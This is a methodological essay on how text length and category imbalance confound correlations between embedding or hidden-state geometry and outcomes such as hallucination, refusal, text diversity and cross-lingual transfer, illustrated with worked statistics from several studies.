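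*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detectors with simple length statistics on short factual questions. Two of the detectors, effective rank and EigenScore, are geometric. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal representations vary across several sampled answers. Among the others, perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were according to its own predictions, and semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives each detector's correlation with answer length and its average AUC over three datasets. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

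| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUC, Llama | AUC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | n/a | n/a | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | n/a | n/a | 0.721 | 0.713 |

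EigenScore and effective rank, the two geometric detectors, correlate strongly with length and perform about as well as it does, whereas semantic entropy beats both length statistics in both models. *The Illusion of Progress* concludes that sophisticated detectors mainly capture length. This is plausible for EigenScore and effective rank, but the paper did not test them among answers of equal length, and even a correlation of 0.83 with length leaves 31% of a detector's variance unexplained. LogDet, another detector based on the spread of hidden states, had length correlations of only −0.19 and 0.31, so length does not confound every geometric measure equally.

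EigenScore's positive correlation with length is more likely to come from short answers than from pooling. Short answers, such as a name or a date, are often identical in every sample and so have no spread. Pooling would not produce a positive correlation, since it makes long texts more similar.

Length can also affect the hallucination labels. Many earlier evaluations labeled an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was too low. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed this test whether or not they were correct. On a set of real search queries, EigenScore's AUC for Mistral was 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with the judge's labels, so much of the apparent link between geometry and hallucination came from the ROUGE scoring rule.

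Length-only baselines can do well in medicine too. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six vision-language models three types of question about 856 chest X-rays and collected 15,408 responses. A logistic regression on response length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised the AUC only to 0.858.

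Without a regression, response length had an AUC of 0.782. The gap between this and the AUC from the regression on length alone is odd, because a logistic regression on one variable keeps the responses in the same order and should barely change the AUC. The two figures may come from different subsets of responses, perhaps because the full regression could only use responses that stated a confidence.

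The type of question explains much of why response length predicts hallucinations. Yes-or-no questions produced short responses with relatively few hallucinations, while requests for a diagnosis produced long responses that usually contained a hallucination. Within question types, the AUC for length was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions.

Even the AUC of 0.789 may have little to do with length. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, selects findings from a fixed list instead of writing a report. Its diagnoses averaged 128 characters, compared with at least 1,399 for the other models, and it hallucinated less often. The published rates imply that it produced about two-thirds of the hallucination-free diagnoses. If the calculation pooled all six models, a rule that only separates BiomedCLIP from the rest would have an AUC of about 0.77. Wang and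 Li also report AUCs of up to 0.908 within single models, but those figures combine the question types. Neither comparison holds both the model and the question type fixed.

A straight line also fits the relationship between length and hallucination rate poorly in their data. The rate was 59% in the shortest fifth of responses, 35% in the next, and then 75%, 93% and 97%. A partial correlation that controls for character count would miss the dip and leave part of the length effect in place.

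### Where the dependence is weak or inconsistent

The relationship between answer length and a detector's score can change from one model to another. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity rose with answer length in Llama and fell with it in Mistral. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency when they tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older open models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* In one of their datasets, which contains responses based on supplied documents with hallucinations marked by hand, Llama-2-13B's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Token count alone detected these hallucinations with an AUC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score.

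The researchers then repeated the analysis within each fifth. The AUC for token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, as expected when lengths barely vary. Two scores based on token probabilities kept AUCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every fifth for Mistral, but fell to near or below chance for both Llama models. A score based on attention weights ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and improved with length in Llama-2-13B, with no such trend in Mistral. A score that passes a length check in one model may therefore fail it in another.

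Sometimes the link to length is too weak to explain the result. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one candidate for the first meaningful token of an answer. Across three models and two datasets, this confidence score predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.90. Its correlation with answer length was between −0.11 and −0.25, and between −0.02 and −0.18 after they controlled for correctness.

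Their adjustment tests whether confidence is related to length after controlling for correctness, but it is more relevant whether confidence predicts correctness after controlling for length. As a rough estimate from the product formula, even if answer length had a correlation of −0.5 with correctness, it could induce a correlation of at most 0.13 between confidence and correctness, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. The answer's eventual length also cannot affect the first token's probabilities, because the model computes them before the rest of the answer exists.

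### What survives when researchers control for length

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models workplace chats in which several sources disagreed about a number. One source supported its estimate either with a suitable statistical method or with jargon from an unsuitable one. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two cases apart from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They then tested it on a subject area that was not in its training data. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the average AUC was 0.92.

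The prompts with unsuitable methods were also shorter, by an average of 5 tokens in venture capital, 26 in marketing and 41 in public health. Length alone separated prompts with suitable and unsuitable methods with AUCs of 0.49, 0.85 and 0.94. Because the unsuitable prompts were shorter in all three areas, a rule based on length could also transfer from one area to another. The average of the three AUCs suggests a baseline of about 0.76 for the probe, well above chance.

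Pradhan and Goley used a regression to find the direction in the hidden states that best tracked length, deleted that direction and trained the probe again. The average AUC fell to 0.79. If the deletion removed all the length information, chance is again the right baseline, and the probe kept about two-thirds of its original advantage over chance.

That estimate could be too low or too high. Length and method vary together in these prompts, so the deleted direction probably carried some information about the method as well. But length information may remain in other directions or in a nonlinear form. The deletion also had uneven effects. A probe trained on marketing and tested on venture capital improved from 0.84 to 0.91, while one trained on venture capital and tested on public health fell from 0.93 to 0.72. The length test covers only one layer of one model.

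A stricter control compares texts of exactly the same length. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, used embeddings to predict how many propositions, or separate units of meaning, human annotators had found in a Wikipedia sentence. Longer sentences usually contain more propositions. The researchers fitted linear probes on 5,062 sentences and tested them on 539 others, using both raw rank correlations and partial rank correlations that controlled for token count. They also checked how often each method correctly ranked pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, using all 2,341 such pairs.

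| Predictor | Raw correlation | Partial correlation | Correct order at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM embedding | 0.83 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Qwen3 0.6B embedding | 0.77 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Qwen3 4B embedding | 0.79 | 0.46 | 71% |
| Token count | 0.81 | n/a | n/a |
| Rule-based proposition counter | 0.66 | −0.18 | 42% |
| Rule-based predicate counter | 0.57 | −0.06 | 48% |

Two of the three embedding probes have weaker raw correlations than a token count. Yet all three retain a clear signal at equal length, while the two rule-based counters do not. Both controls give this result, which matters because the comparison at equal length does not assume that the effect of length is linear. The probes still depend heavily on length. The partial correlation formula, applied to MiniLM's figures, implies that its predictions correlate at about 0.8 with token count.

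These probes learned from labelled examples, so they could use whichever combination of embedding entries tracked the number of propositions. A fixed geometric measure can't be adjusted to fit the labels. In a pilot on 48 sentences, Li and colleagues embedded each sentence's propositions separately and estimated how many dimensions the embeddings filled. The estimate correlated moderately with rule-based proposition counts, but the correlation fell to between 0.07 and 0.09 after they controlled for token count. The pilot is too small to rule out a modest remaining relationship.

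In both studies, the target was a property of the text. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the estimated intrinsic dimension of each text's token states with the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. The two correlated significantly when the loss was summed over all tokens, but only weakly when it was averaged per token.

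A text's total loss depends on its length because it is a sum over tokens. A 200-token text with an average loss of 3 per token has a total loss of 600, while an 800-token text with an average of 2.5 has a total of 2,000, even though the model predicts the longer text's tokens better on average. Any measure that changes with length will tend to correlate with total loss.

Pedashenko and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little connection between intrinsic dimension and loss. Intrinsic dimension depends only on how the token states lie relative to one another, whereas the loss also depends on how they line up with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token. Two texts can therefore have the same dimension and different losses. Neither quantity determines the other, but they could still correlate in practice, and some dependence did remain at very low dimensions. Dividing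 by length is a cruder adjustment than comparing texts of equal length, because the average loss per token may vary with length.

### When length is part of the mechanism

Removing the effect of length is a mistake if the model's internal state affects the output through length. Prompt length and response length have different roles, so they need separate causal diagrams.

The earlier confounder diagram applies to prompt length, so holding length constant is reasonable. But length may also affect the output by changing the hidden state. In that case, comparing prompts of equal length still shows whether the state matters, but it removes the variation in the state that length causes. A researcher studying how longer prompts lead to refusals shouldn't remove that variation.

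Response length comes after the prompt. A model assigns a probability to ending the response at every step, so its hidden states must carry some information about when to stop, and they may encode the remaining length well in advance. If longer responses leave more room for error, the diagram is

hidden state at end of prompt → response length → errors

In this diagram, response length is a mediator. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 along the two arrows and no other link, the hidden state and the errors have a correlation of 0.30, and controlling for response length reduces it to zero. The confounding example gave the same numbers, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from the correlations alone. Here, however, the hidden state does affect the errors.

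The role of response length changes again when the geometric measure comes from the response itself, as in hallucination detection:

response embedding ← response length → hallucination label

Length is a possible confounder, especially if the scoring rule penalises long answers. It may also be a symptom of the uncertainty the detector is meant to find. If an uncertain model adds hedges and guesses, uncertainty makes the answer both longer and less reliable. Controlling for length then removes part of the uncertainty signal along with any artefact.

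Controlling for response length can even create a correlation. Suppose the hidden state affects how long the response is but has no effect on errors, while the difficulty of the question affects both length and errors:

hidden state → response length ← difficulty → errors

The hidden state and the errors are uncorrelated. But among responses of equal length, a state that leads to long responses tends to occur with an easier question, because a hard question would have made the response even longer. If response length has a correlation of 0.5 with both the state and the errors, the partial correlation between state and errors is −0.25/0.75, or −0.33. The unadjusted correlation is the right one in this case.

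### Setting length instead of adjusting for it

Statistical adjustment uses naturally occurring lengths, along with whatever influenced them, whereas an experiment can set length directly. *The Illusion of Progress* did this by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers. The facts stayed the same, but on the search-query dataset the AUC measured against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. This is more direct evidence that length can inflate the evaluation than any partial correlation could provide.

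Changing the prompt is a less precise way to change response length. When Wang and Li replaced requests for open-ended descriptions with yes-or-no questions, hallucination rates in the text-writing models fell by 18 to 75 percentage points. They attribute the drop to shorter responses. But a yes-or-no question also changes the task, because it asks about one finding instead of all of them and so gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

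A better design would keep the task the same and assign length at random. For example, an agent (a model that completes tasks through actions such as running commands) may take more actions on hard tasks and also fail at them more often. A researcher could instead instruct it to use exactly 5, 10 or 20 actions, choosing the number at random for each task, so that the three groups of tasks are equally hard on average. If the spread of the agent's hidden states and its failure rate both differ between the groups, the researcher can attribute both differences to the assigned number of actions.

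Fixing the number of actions at 10 in the instruction also makes the correlation between spread and failure within that group easier to interpret, because task difficulty no longer influences the count. Runs that happened to take 10 actions include both slow runs on easy tasks and quick runs on hard tasks, and this mix can produce a spurious correlation like the −0.33 above.

This works only if the agent follows the instruction. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that models often ignored explicit requests to be brief. If the agent exceeds its limit mainly on hard tasks, the number of actions again depends on difficulty. Comparing groups by the number of actions assigned, not the number taken, preserves the randomisation, but it estimates the effect of the instruction rather than of the number of actions. The instruction might also change the agent's strategy. For example, the agent might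 skip checks when it has only five actions. The experiment would then measure the combined effect of fewer actions and a different strategy.

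## Measuring and removing the length effect

Researchers cannot set the length of texts that people have already written, but they can estimate the effect that length alone would produce in those texts and then try to remove it from their results. The most detailed attempt so far began with an error in a study of Reddit.

### A break that came from shorter comments

*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdraws the main claim of the paper's first version, that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 while progressive users did not. Liu based that claim on 6.06 million comments posted between 2019 and 2025 in r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label their own politics. For each group and month, Liu had computed the average cosine similarity between mean-pooled DeBERTa embeddings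 of the comments.

The study used DeBERTa only to measure comments written by people, perhaps some of them with AI help. It did not examine how DeBERTa works or test ChatGPT. But researchers use the same kind of tool to measure chat models' responses, and the same error can occur there.

Among right-wing users in r/AskConservatives, the average cosine fell for several years and then levelled off. Liu fitted a straight line to the months before December 2022, extended it, and found that later months lay 0.0081 above it. These users' comments also got shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped getting shorter. Shorter comments have lower cosines under DeBERTa, so the average would have fallen and levelled off even if nobody had changed what they wrote about.

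For example, suppose a series falls by 10 units over two years and then stays flat. A line fitted to the first four years slopes down by 2.5 units a year and ends 2.5 units below the series. An analyst who places the cutoff at the end of year four will find a jump of 2.5 units, even though the series stopped changing two years earlier.

### Estimating how much length explains

Liu and Shu tested this explanation on a sample of 915,225 of the comments, which they encoded with DeBERTa, BGE and mpnet. They focused on the asymmetry, which is the break among right-wing users in r/AskConservatives minus the break among left-wing users in r/AskALiberal. With DeBERTa, the asymmetry was 0.0089 (p = 0.021).

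Their truncation test, described earlier, shows whether an encoder responds to length at all. Across 20,000 comments, the average cosine under DeBERTa rose from 0.904 for the first 10 words to 0.968 for the first 150, a difference eight times the reported break. Under BGE it rose more, from 0.452 to 0.612. The test doesn't completely isolate token count, because the first 10 words of a comment also contain less content than the first 150. It also doesn't show how much of the asymmetry is due to length, because that depends on how the lengths in each group changed.

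Liu and Shu tested this with a length placebo. They replaced each comment in a given group and month with a random comment from the same length band, drawn from all groups and all months. Each band's upper limit was 1.4 times its lower limit. The substitution kept each month's mix of lengths but scrambled topic, politics, date and author. They then recomputed the average cosines, reran the whole analysis and repeated the procedure 50 times.

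The placebo data produced an average asymmetry of 0.0072, or 81% of the observed asymmetry. The remaining 0.0017 is less than half of the standard error implied by the reported p-value, so there is no good reason to think that anything besides length was involved. The placebo series also had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed series for the right-wing group, but this is weak evidence of a length effect, because two series that fall and then flatten together will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

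Short comments may differ from long ones in content, and the placebo's estimate of the length effect includes any such differences. To exclude them, the researchers ran a simulation with fixed content. They took 8,000 comments of at least 200 words and encoded each at 13 lengths. For every group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from this pool and cut each to a length drawn from the real distribution for that group and month. All groups and months therefore had the same content on average, and only the lengths differed. The simulated asymmetry was 0.0069, or 78% of the observed asymmetry. With BGE, the share was 96%.

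The simulation has the opposite weakness to the placebo, because the first 10 words of a long comment are not a typical 10-word comment. The two methods still give nearly the same share, so together they are better evidence than either figure alone. In the simulation, the significance test also gave a p-value below 0.05 in 10–15% of runs where lengths did not change, so the original result was weaker evidence than its p-value suggested.

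### Where the length effect lies in the embedding

For a large set of vectors of norm 1, the average pairwise cosine is almost exactly the squared norm of their mean vector. Suppose every comment's vector has 0.8 in the first coordinate and either 0.6 or −0.6 in the second, equally often. The mean is (0.8, 0), so the average cosine is 0.64. The first coordinate accounts for 64% of each vector's squared norm but for all of the average cosine, because the second coordinate, where the comments differ, averages to zero.

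Liu and Shu used this fact to split the average cosine into contributions from separate directions. For DeBERTa embeddings, the leading direction accounted for 92.5% of the squared norm and 99.9% of the average cosine. It also accounted for 0.0065 of the 0.0089 asymmetry, and the next four directions accounted for another 0.0022. The average cosine was meant to measure how alike the comments were, but it reflected almost nothing that distinguishes one comment from another.

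A dominant direction does not prove a length effect. Under mpnet, the leading direction contributed 94.4% of the average cosine, but the strongest link with length appeared in directions 6 to 20.

The first version of the Reddit paper also included supporting evidence that did not use embeddings. It measured word entropy, or how varied the words in a comment are, and found that the monthly spread in entropy had narrowed much more on the right than on the left. In the reanalysis, Liu found that this spread correlated with the spread in comment length at 0.98 on the right and 0.96 on the left. Among comments of similar length, the spread in entropy narrowed equally in both groups, so the entropy and embedding results had agreed because both depended on length.

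### Stack Exchange, where texts grew longer

Liu and Shu repeated the analysis on 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, the average cosine under DeBERTa jumped after November 2022, as it would if people had started pasting in similar answers from ChatGPT. But the answers also got longer, from an average of 103 words to 109 on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other.

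| Site | Observed jump | Jump in the length placebo | Jump after regressing out the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 1.62 | 1.90 | −0.32 |
| Unix & Linux | 1.63 | 2.09 | −0.05 |

The jumps are measured in standard deviations of each monthly series. The placebo produced larger jumps than the real answers, so length is enough to explain the jumps in the real answers. The placebo tracked the other sites less closely, with a median correlation of 0.63 across all eight sites.

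The effect of length on the encoders also varied with the data. BGE's average cosine rose strongly with length on Reddit but was nearly flat on Stack Exchange, and mpnet's fell with length up to about 40 words. Researchers therefore can't rely on the length effect another paper reports for an encoder, and should run the truncation test on their own texts.

### Matching and stratifying by length

There are several ways to remove the effect of length. The table shows the Reddit asymmetry after some of them, using the full period from 2019. Each estimate is in standard deviations of its own series, so an estimate can be large partly because its series hardly varies.

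| Measure | DeBERTa | BGE | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 3.96 | 2.63 | 0.67 |
| Raw cosine, length placebo regressed out | 0.59 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Raw cosine within length strata | 1.09 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Centred and renormalised | 8.87 | 3.28 | 1.59 |
| Centred and renormalised, within length strata | 3.05 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Exact matching, which the table does not include, compares only texts with the same number of tokens. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in a study of language models themselves, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They scored 800 words by how much each shifted a model's answers to 150 questions, and by how similar the word's hidden states were across 128 sentences. Words with more influence on the answers had more stable hidden states. But models split rare words into more tokens, which could produce both properties.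 The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with words of exactly two tokens and report that the pattern held in eight decoder-only models.

Exact matching on token count works whatever the shape of the length effect, but it does not remove differences in content variety between texts of the same length. It can also hide a real effect that occurs only at the excluded lengths. Common words such as "he" are usually single tokens, so a two-token sample probably excludes many of the least informative words.

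Stratifying by length is a looser form of matching that keeps more of the data. Liu and Shu divided the comments into five strata at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed the average cosine within each stratum, and averaged the five results with equal weight. This assumes that lengths within a stratum stay about the same over time. They may not, since the longest comments in the 47-to-86-word stratum are almost twice as long as the shortest, and the top stratum has no upper limit. When Liu ran a length placebo on the stratified measure, the placebo still correlated with the observed series at 0.17 under mpnet, 0.36 under DeBERTa and 0.41 under BGE.

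Stratification can also hide a real change. If AI tools led everyone to write answers of about 80 words, the texts would become more alike in length, and a stratified measure would not detect it. Stratification did preserve at least one change in the Reddit data, a convergence between left-wing and right-wing comments in r/AskConservatives that began before ChatGPT existed. Within length strata, the squared distance between the average comments of the two sides fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, whereas a length placebo never exceeded 0.001.

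Using strata, mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, Liu's reanalysis estimated a break of 0.13 standard deviations among right-wing users (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.96 under the original measure. This is fairly good evidence against a break of the claimed size. The evidence on the asymmetry is much weaker. The estimated asymmetry fell from 2.38 to 0.04, but the design could reliably detect only an asymmetry of 3.5 or more, so it could easily have missed one as large as originally claimed.

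### Regression and linear erasure

Regression keeps all the texts and subtracts what length predicts. When Liu and Shu added each month's average word count to their model and let its effect differ between groups, the asymmetry fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024. This assumes that the effect is linear in the average, but two months with the same average can contain very different mixes of short and long comments. Regressing on the length placebo avoids this problem, because the placebo passes the whole mix of lengths through the encoder. Both methods can also remove a real change that follows the same path over time as length, and many things may have followed a path as simple as falling for two years and then flattening.

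Linear erasure works on the embeddings themselves. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used a method called LEACE, which looks for a matrix P that solves

minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

Here X is the embedding and C is a recorded confounder, such as the language of the text. The method removes all linear correlation between X and C while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It then adds back the part of the overall mean that the projection removed. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict C better than a constant guess.

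The researchers erased language and source rather than length. One test used an encoder to match German summaries of Swiss court cases with Italian summaries of the same cases. The correct match ranked first 18% of the time before erasure and 83% afterwards. Erasers trained on one collection also did not lower scores on unrelated benchmarks.

Their derivation assumes that content and confounder are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of length. Suppose one entry of an embedding records length and another records how technical the text is, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Erasing length removes the first entry completely and 36% of the variance of the second. If the model responds to technical content, this erases part of the real signal, as may have happened with Pradhan and Goley's probe.

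Erasure can also leave much of the length effect in place. Language tends to shift whole groups of texts to a different region of the embedding space, and a linear method can shift them back. Mean pooling also makes the spread of texts around a shared vector depend on their length. In the pooling formula, the average embedding before any scaling is the same at every length, so the embeddings have zero covariance with length and LEACE has nothing to remove.

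Scaling the embeddings to norm 1 creates a linear trace of length. Erasing that trace makes the dot products between unrelated texts independent of length, but their cosines still depend on it. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of unrelated 10-token and 160-token texts, with ρ, the noise-to-shared-vector ratio in the formula, equal to 40. The cosine is then 0.20 between two short texts and 0.80 between two long ones. Along the shared direction, the short texts have a coordinate of 0.447 and the long ones 0.894. Erasure changes both to the average, 0.671, so the dot product of any two unrelated texts becomes 0.45. The short texts still contain more noise, so they have larger norms, and recomputing the cosines gives 0.36 for two short texts and 0.69 for two long ones.

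### Centring and removing directions

Centring subtracts the mean embedding from each text's embedding. Most analysts then renormalise each vector to norm 1 or take cosines, which has the same effect. The method assumes that the mean represents what unrelated texts share and that this shared part is equally strong in every text. The second assumption fails when texts differ in length. In the example above, subtracting the average coordinate of 0.671 leaves the short texts at −0.224 and the long ones at +0.224. Texts of similar length therefore still share a remainder if they are short or long, but almost none if they are of medium length.

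This predicts a U-shaped relationship between average cosine and length, which Liu and Shu found. After centring, the average cosine under DeBERTa was 0.337 for comments cut to 10 words, 0.026 at 40 words and 0.321 at 150. The table's large estimate for centred DeBERTa embeddings probably comes from this curve.

Removing leading directions goes further and deletes one or more whole dimensions, on the assumption that they contain the unwanted variation but not the content. Under mpnet, the length signal was in other directions. Under DeBERTa, deleting the leading direction gave an asymmetry of 15.1 standard deviations (p = 0.09) when the analysis started in 2019 and −2.3 (p = 0.03) when it started in 2021. This correction is not usable here because the sign of the result depends on the starting year. When Fan and colleagues removed leading directions, the gains were less consistent than with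 LEACE and performance on general benchmarks dropped sharply, which suggests that the deleted directions contained useful content.

### How centring reversed a genuine effect

In an experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser asked people to write short stories and gave some of the writers story ideas from an AI. The stories by writers who received AI ideas were more alike than the other stories. Because Doshi and Hauser assigned the ideas at random, the experiment is a useful test of whether a correction preserves a real effect.

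Liu and Shu re-encoded the 293 stories. With raw embeddings, writers given one AI idea still produced more similar stories under all three encoders, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centring and renormalising the embeddings, the effect reversed, to −0.39 under BGE, −0.30 under DeBERTa and −0.23 under mpnet.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the reversal. Suppose the average cosine is 0.64 between two AI-assisted stories, 0.60 between two unassisted stories, and 0.575 between one of each. For vectors of norm 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the AI-assisted stories are more alike, with an average squared distance of 0.72 compared with 0.80 for the unassisted ones.

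Two-thirds of the stories are AI-assisted, as in the experiment, so the overall mean lies closer to them. Subtracting that mean moves every story by the same vector, so the distances stay at 0.72 and 0.80. But the AI-assisted stories are now closer to the origin than the others, with an average squared norm of 0.37 compared with 0.44.

Renormalising divides each story's embedding by its norm. This stretches the AI-assisted embeddings more because their norms are smaller. The average squared distance between AI-assisted stories grows to 0.72/0.37 = 1.95, while that between unassisted stories grows to 0.80/0.44 = 1.82. The corresponding cosines are 0.03 and 0.09, so the unassisted stories now look more alike.

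Skipping the renormalisation is not enough if the analyst then averages dot products. In the example, the average dot product after centring is 0.01 for AI-assisted stories and 0.04 for the others, so the AI-assisted stories again wrongly appear less similar to each other. After centring, this average measures how far a group's mean lies from the overall mean, not how tightly the group's members cluster.

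The squared distance from each story to the average of the other stories in its group avoids both problems, since shifting every embedding by the same vector does not change it. With this measure, Liu and Shu recovered the effect at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. But the measure does not remove the effect of length, and the AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer. With length controlled, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06). Computing the distances only among stories of similar length would address both confounds, if there are enough texts.

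### When shorter responses look more diverse

Some researchers dismiss length as a confound because its effect appears to go in the wrong direction to explain their result. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. They asked 15 models to write metaphors about 12 topics and tested whether rewording the request made the responses more varied. Their main encoder was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and one of their diversity measures was in effect one minus the average cosine similarity.

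All five rewordings increased the average diversity of the pooled responses. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised diversity the most, from 0.341 to 0.443. Those responses were also the shortest, about 26% shorter than the originals. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that length cannot explain the gains. They also report that longer responses went with smaller gains across rewordings and topics (rank correlation of −0.34 for the pooled responses).

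Under the pooling formula, however, shorter texts have lower cosines, so they look more diverse. A length effect would produce both observations. If every response became 26% shorter, an average cosine of 0.659 would fall to 0.589, and this drop of 0.070 is about two-thirds of the observed gain in diversity. This is probably an overestimate, because responses to the same request share a topic that does not average out.

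Whether the formula applies depends on the encoder. OpenAI's encoder returns only a final vector, so an outside researcher can't check whether it averages token states. The researcher also can't assume that training removed the length effect, because BGE is sensitive to length despite its training. The results were similar with a second encoder, EmbeddingGemma, but both encoders could have the same length effect.

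Another result from the same experiment is stronger evidence. Asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain made the responses about three times as long, yet their diversity rose by at least 9.7%. Under the pooling formula, tripling the length would have cut diversity from 0.341 to about 0.15. Because the poet prompt raised diversity with shorter responses, length could explain both gains only if its effect on measured diversity changed direction as length increased.

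So rewording probably did make the responses more varied, at least as the encoder measures variety. A method that uses no embeddings also gives some support for this. When a language model sorted the responses by their central idea, the most common idea's share of the responses it could classify fell from 48% to 34% under the poet prompt, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The ranking of the prompts is less certain, because the poet prompt's lead over rewordings with longer responses may be partly a length effect. Cutting all the responses to the same number of tokens before embedding them would help to show how much of the lead is due to length.

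## How uneven categories create, hide or reverse a correlation

Categories of text differ in many properties besides length. In the invented study, intrusion prompts are longer than everyday questions, use different words and get more refusals. Any difference between category averages contributes to a correlation computed over all the data. Category imbalance determines how much each difference counts but doesn't create it, so giving every category the same number of texts doesn't remove the differences.

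### Splitting the covariance

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Take a geometric measure G and an output O, and let p_k be the share of texts in category k. A text's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its category's mean plus that category mean's deviation from the overall mean. Multiplying these out for G and O and averaging over all texts gives

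Cov(G, O) = Σ p_k Cov_k(G, O) + Σ p_k (Ḡ_k − Ḡ)(Ō_k − Ō)

Here Cov_k is the covariance inside category k, Ḡ_k and Ō_k are the category's means, and Ḡ and Ō are the overall means. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a category's own mean average to zero. The first sum is the within-category part, and the second is the between-category part, which depends only on the category means and shares.

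With two categories, the between-category part simplifies to

p(1 − p)(Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₂)(Ō₁ − Ō₂)

where p is the share of either category. It is zero if the categories have the same mean on either variable. Otherwise it is largest when p is one half, so balancing two categories makes the distortion as large as it can be.

Suppose category A has three texts with (G, O) values of (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 7), and category B has three with (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 3). Within each category, G and O rise together perfectly. But the category means are (2, 6) and (6, 2), so the between-category part of the covariance is 0.25 × (−4) × 4 = −4, while the within-category part is 0.67. The overall correlation is −0.71. This is Simpson's paradox, in which the overall trend is opposite to the trend in every category.

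Repeating A's texts more often than B's changes the shares but not the means:

| Share of category A | Within-category part | Between-category part | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | −4.00 | −0.71 |
| 90% | 0.67 | −1.44 | −0.37 |
| 99% | 0.67 | −0.16 | +0.62 |

With three or more categories, imbalance can also create a between-category part that is absent from balanced data. If the category means are (0, 0) for A, (1, 1) for B and (1, −1) for C, the between-category part is p_A(p_B − p_C). It is positive if B is larger than C, negative if C is larger, and zero if they are equal. Balancing removes it here only because the differences between these means happen to cancel.

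### Reversals in real data

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, found a reversal in perfectly balanced data. They trained three multilingual models to find names and dates in one African language and tested them in another, for all 132 ordered pairs of 12 languages. They examined whether embeddings could predict the results. Their geometric measure, the cosine gap, is the average cosine between sentences and their translations minus the average over all pairings of sentences. F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1.

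| Data | Language pairs | Rank correlation of cosine gap and F1 | Average cosine gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 132 | +0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | 132 | +0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | 132 | +0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| All three models | 396 | −0.18 | n/a | n/a |

The categories here are the models, and each supplies exactly a third of the data. AfriBERTa has by far the largest cosine gap and the lowest F1, which is enough to reverse the overall correlation. The gaps probably differ partly because the models differ in anisotropy. If all of a model's cosines are close to 1, translations can't score much higher than unrelated sentences.

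Even the correlations within each model mix target languages that differ in difficulty. F1 was 25–27% higher for target languages that appeared in a model's pretraining data. Someone choosing a training language for one target should therefore compare candidates for that target only. Idris and colleagues also made this comparison, though with only 12 targets per model. The candidate with the largest cosine gap was the best choice for six targets with AfriBERTa (50%), three with AfroXLM-R (25%) and four with Serengeti (33%), compared with 9% for a random choice.

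Uneven categories can also reverse a correlation. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, compared two geometric measures for 500 words from PTT, a Taiwanese forum: how far a word's embedding moved from month to month, and how much its embeddings varied between contexts. The rank correlation between the measures was +0.23 among 91 function words (such as "because") and +0.19 among 373 content words, but −0.20 overall. They attribute the reversal to function words ranking high on monthly movement and low on variation between contexts.

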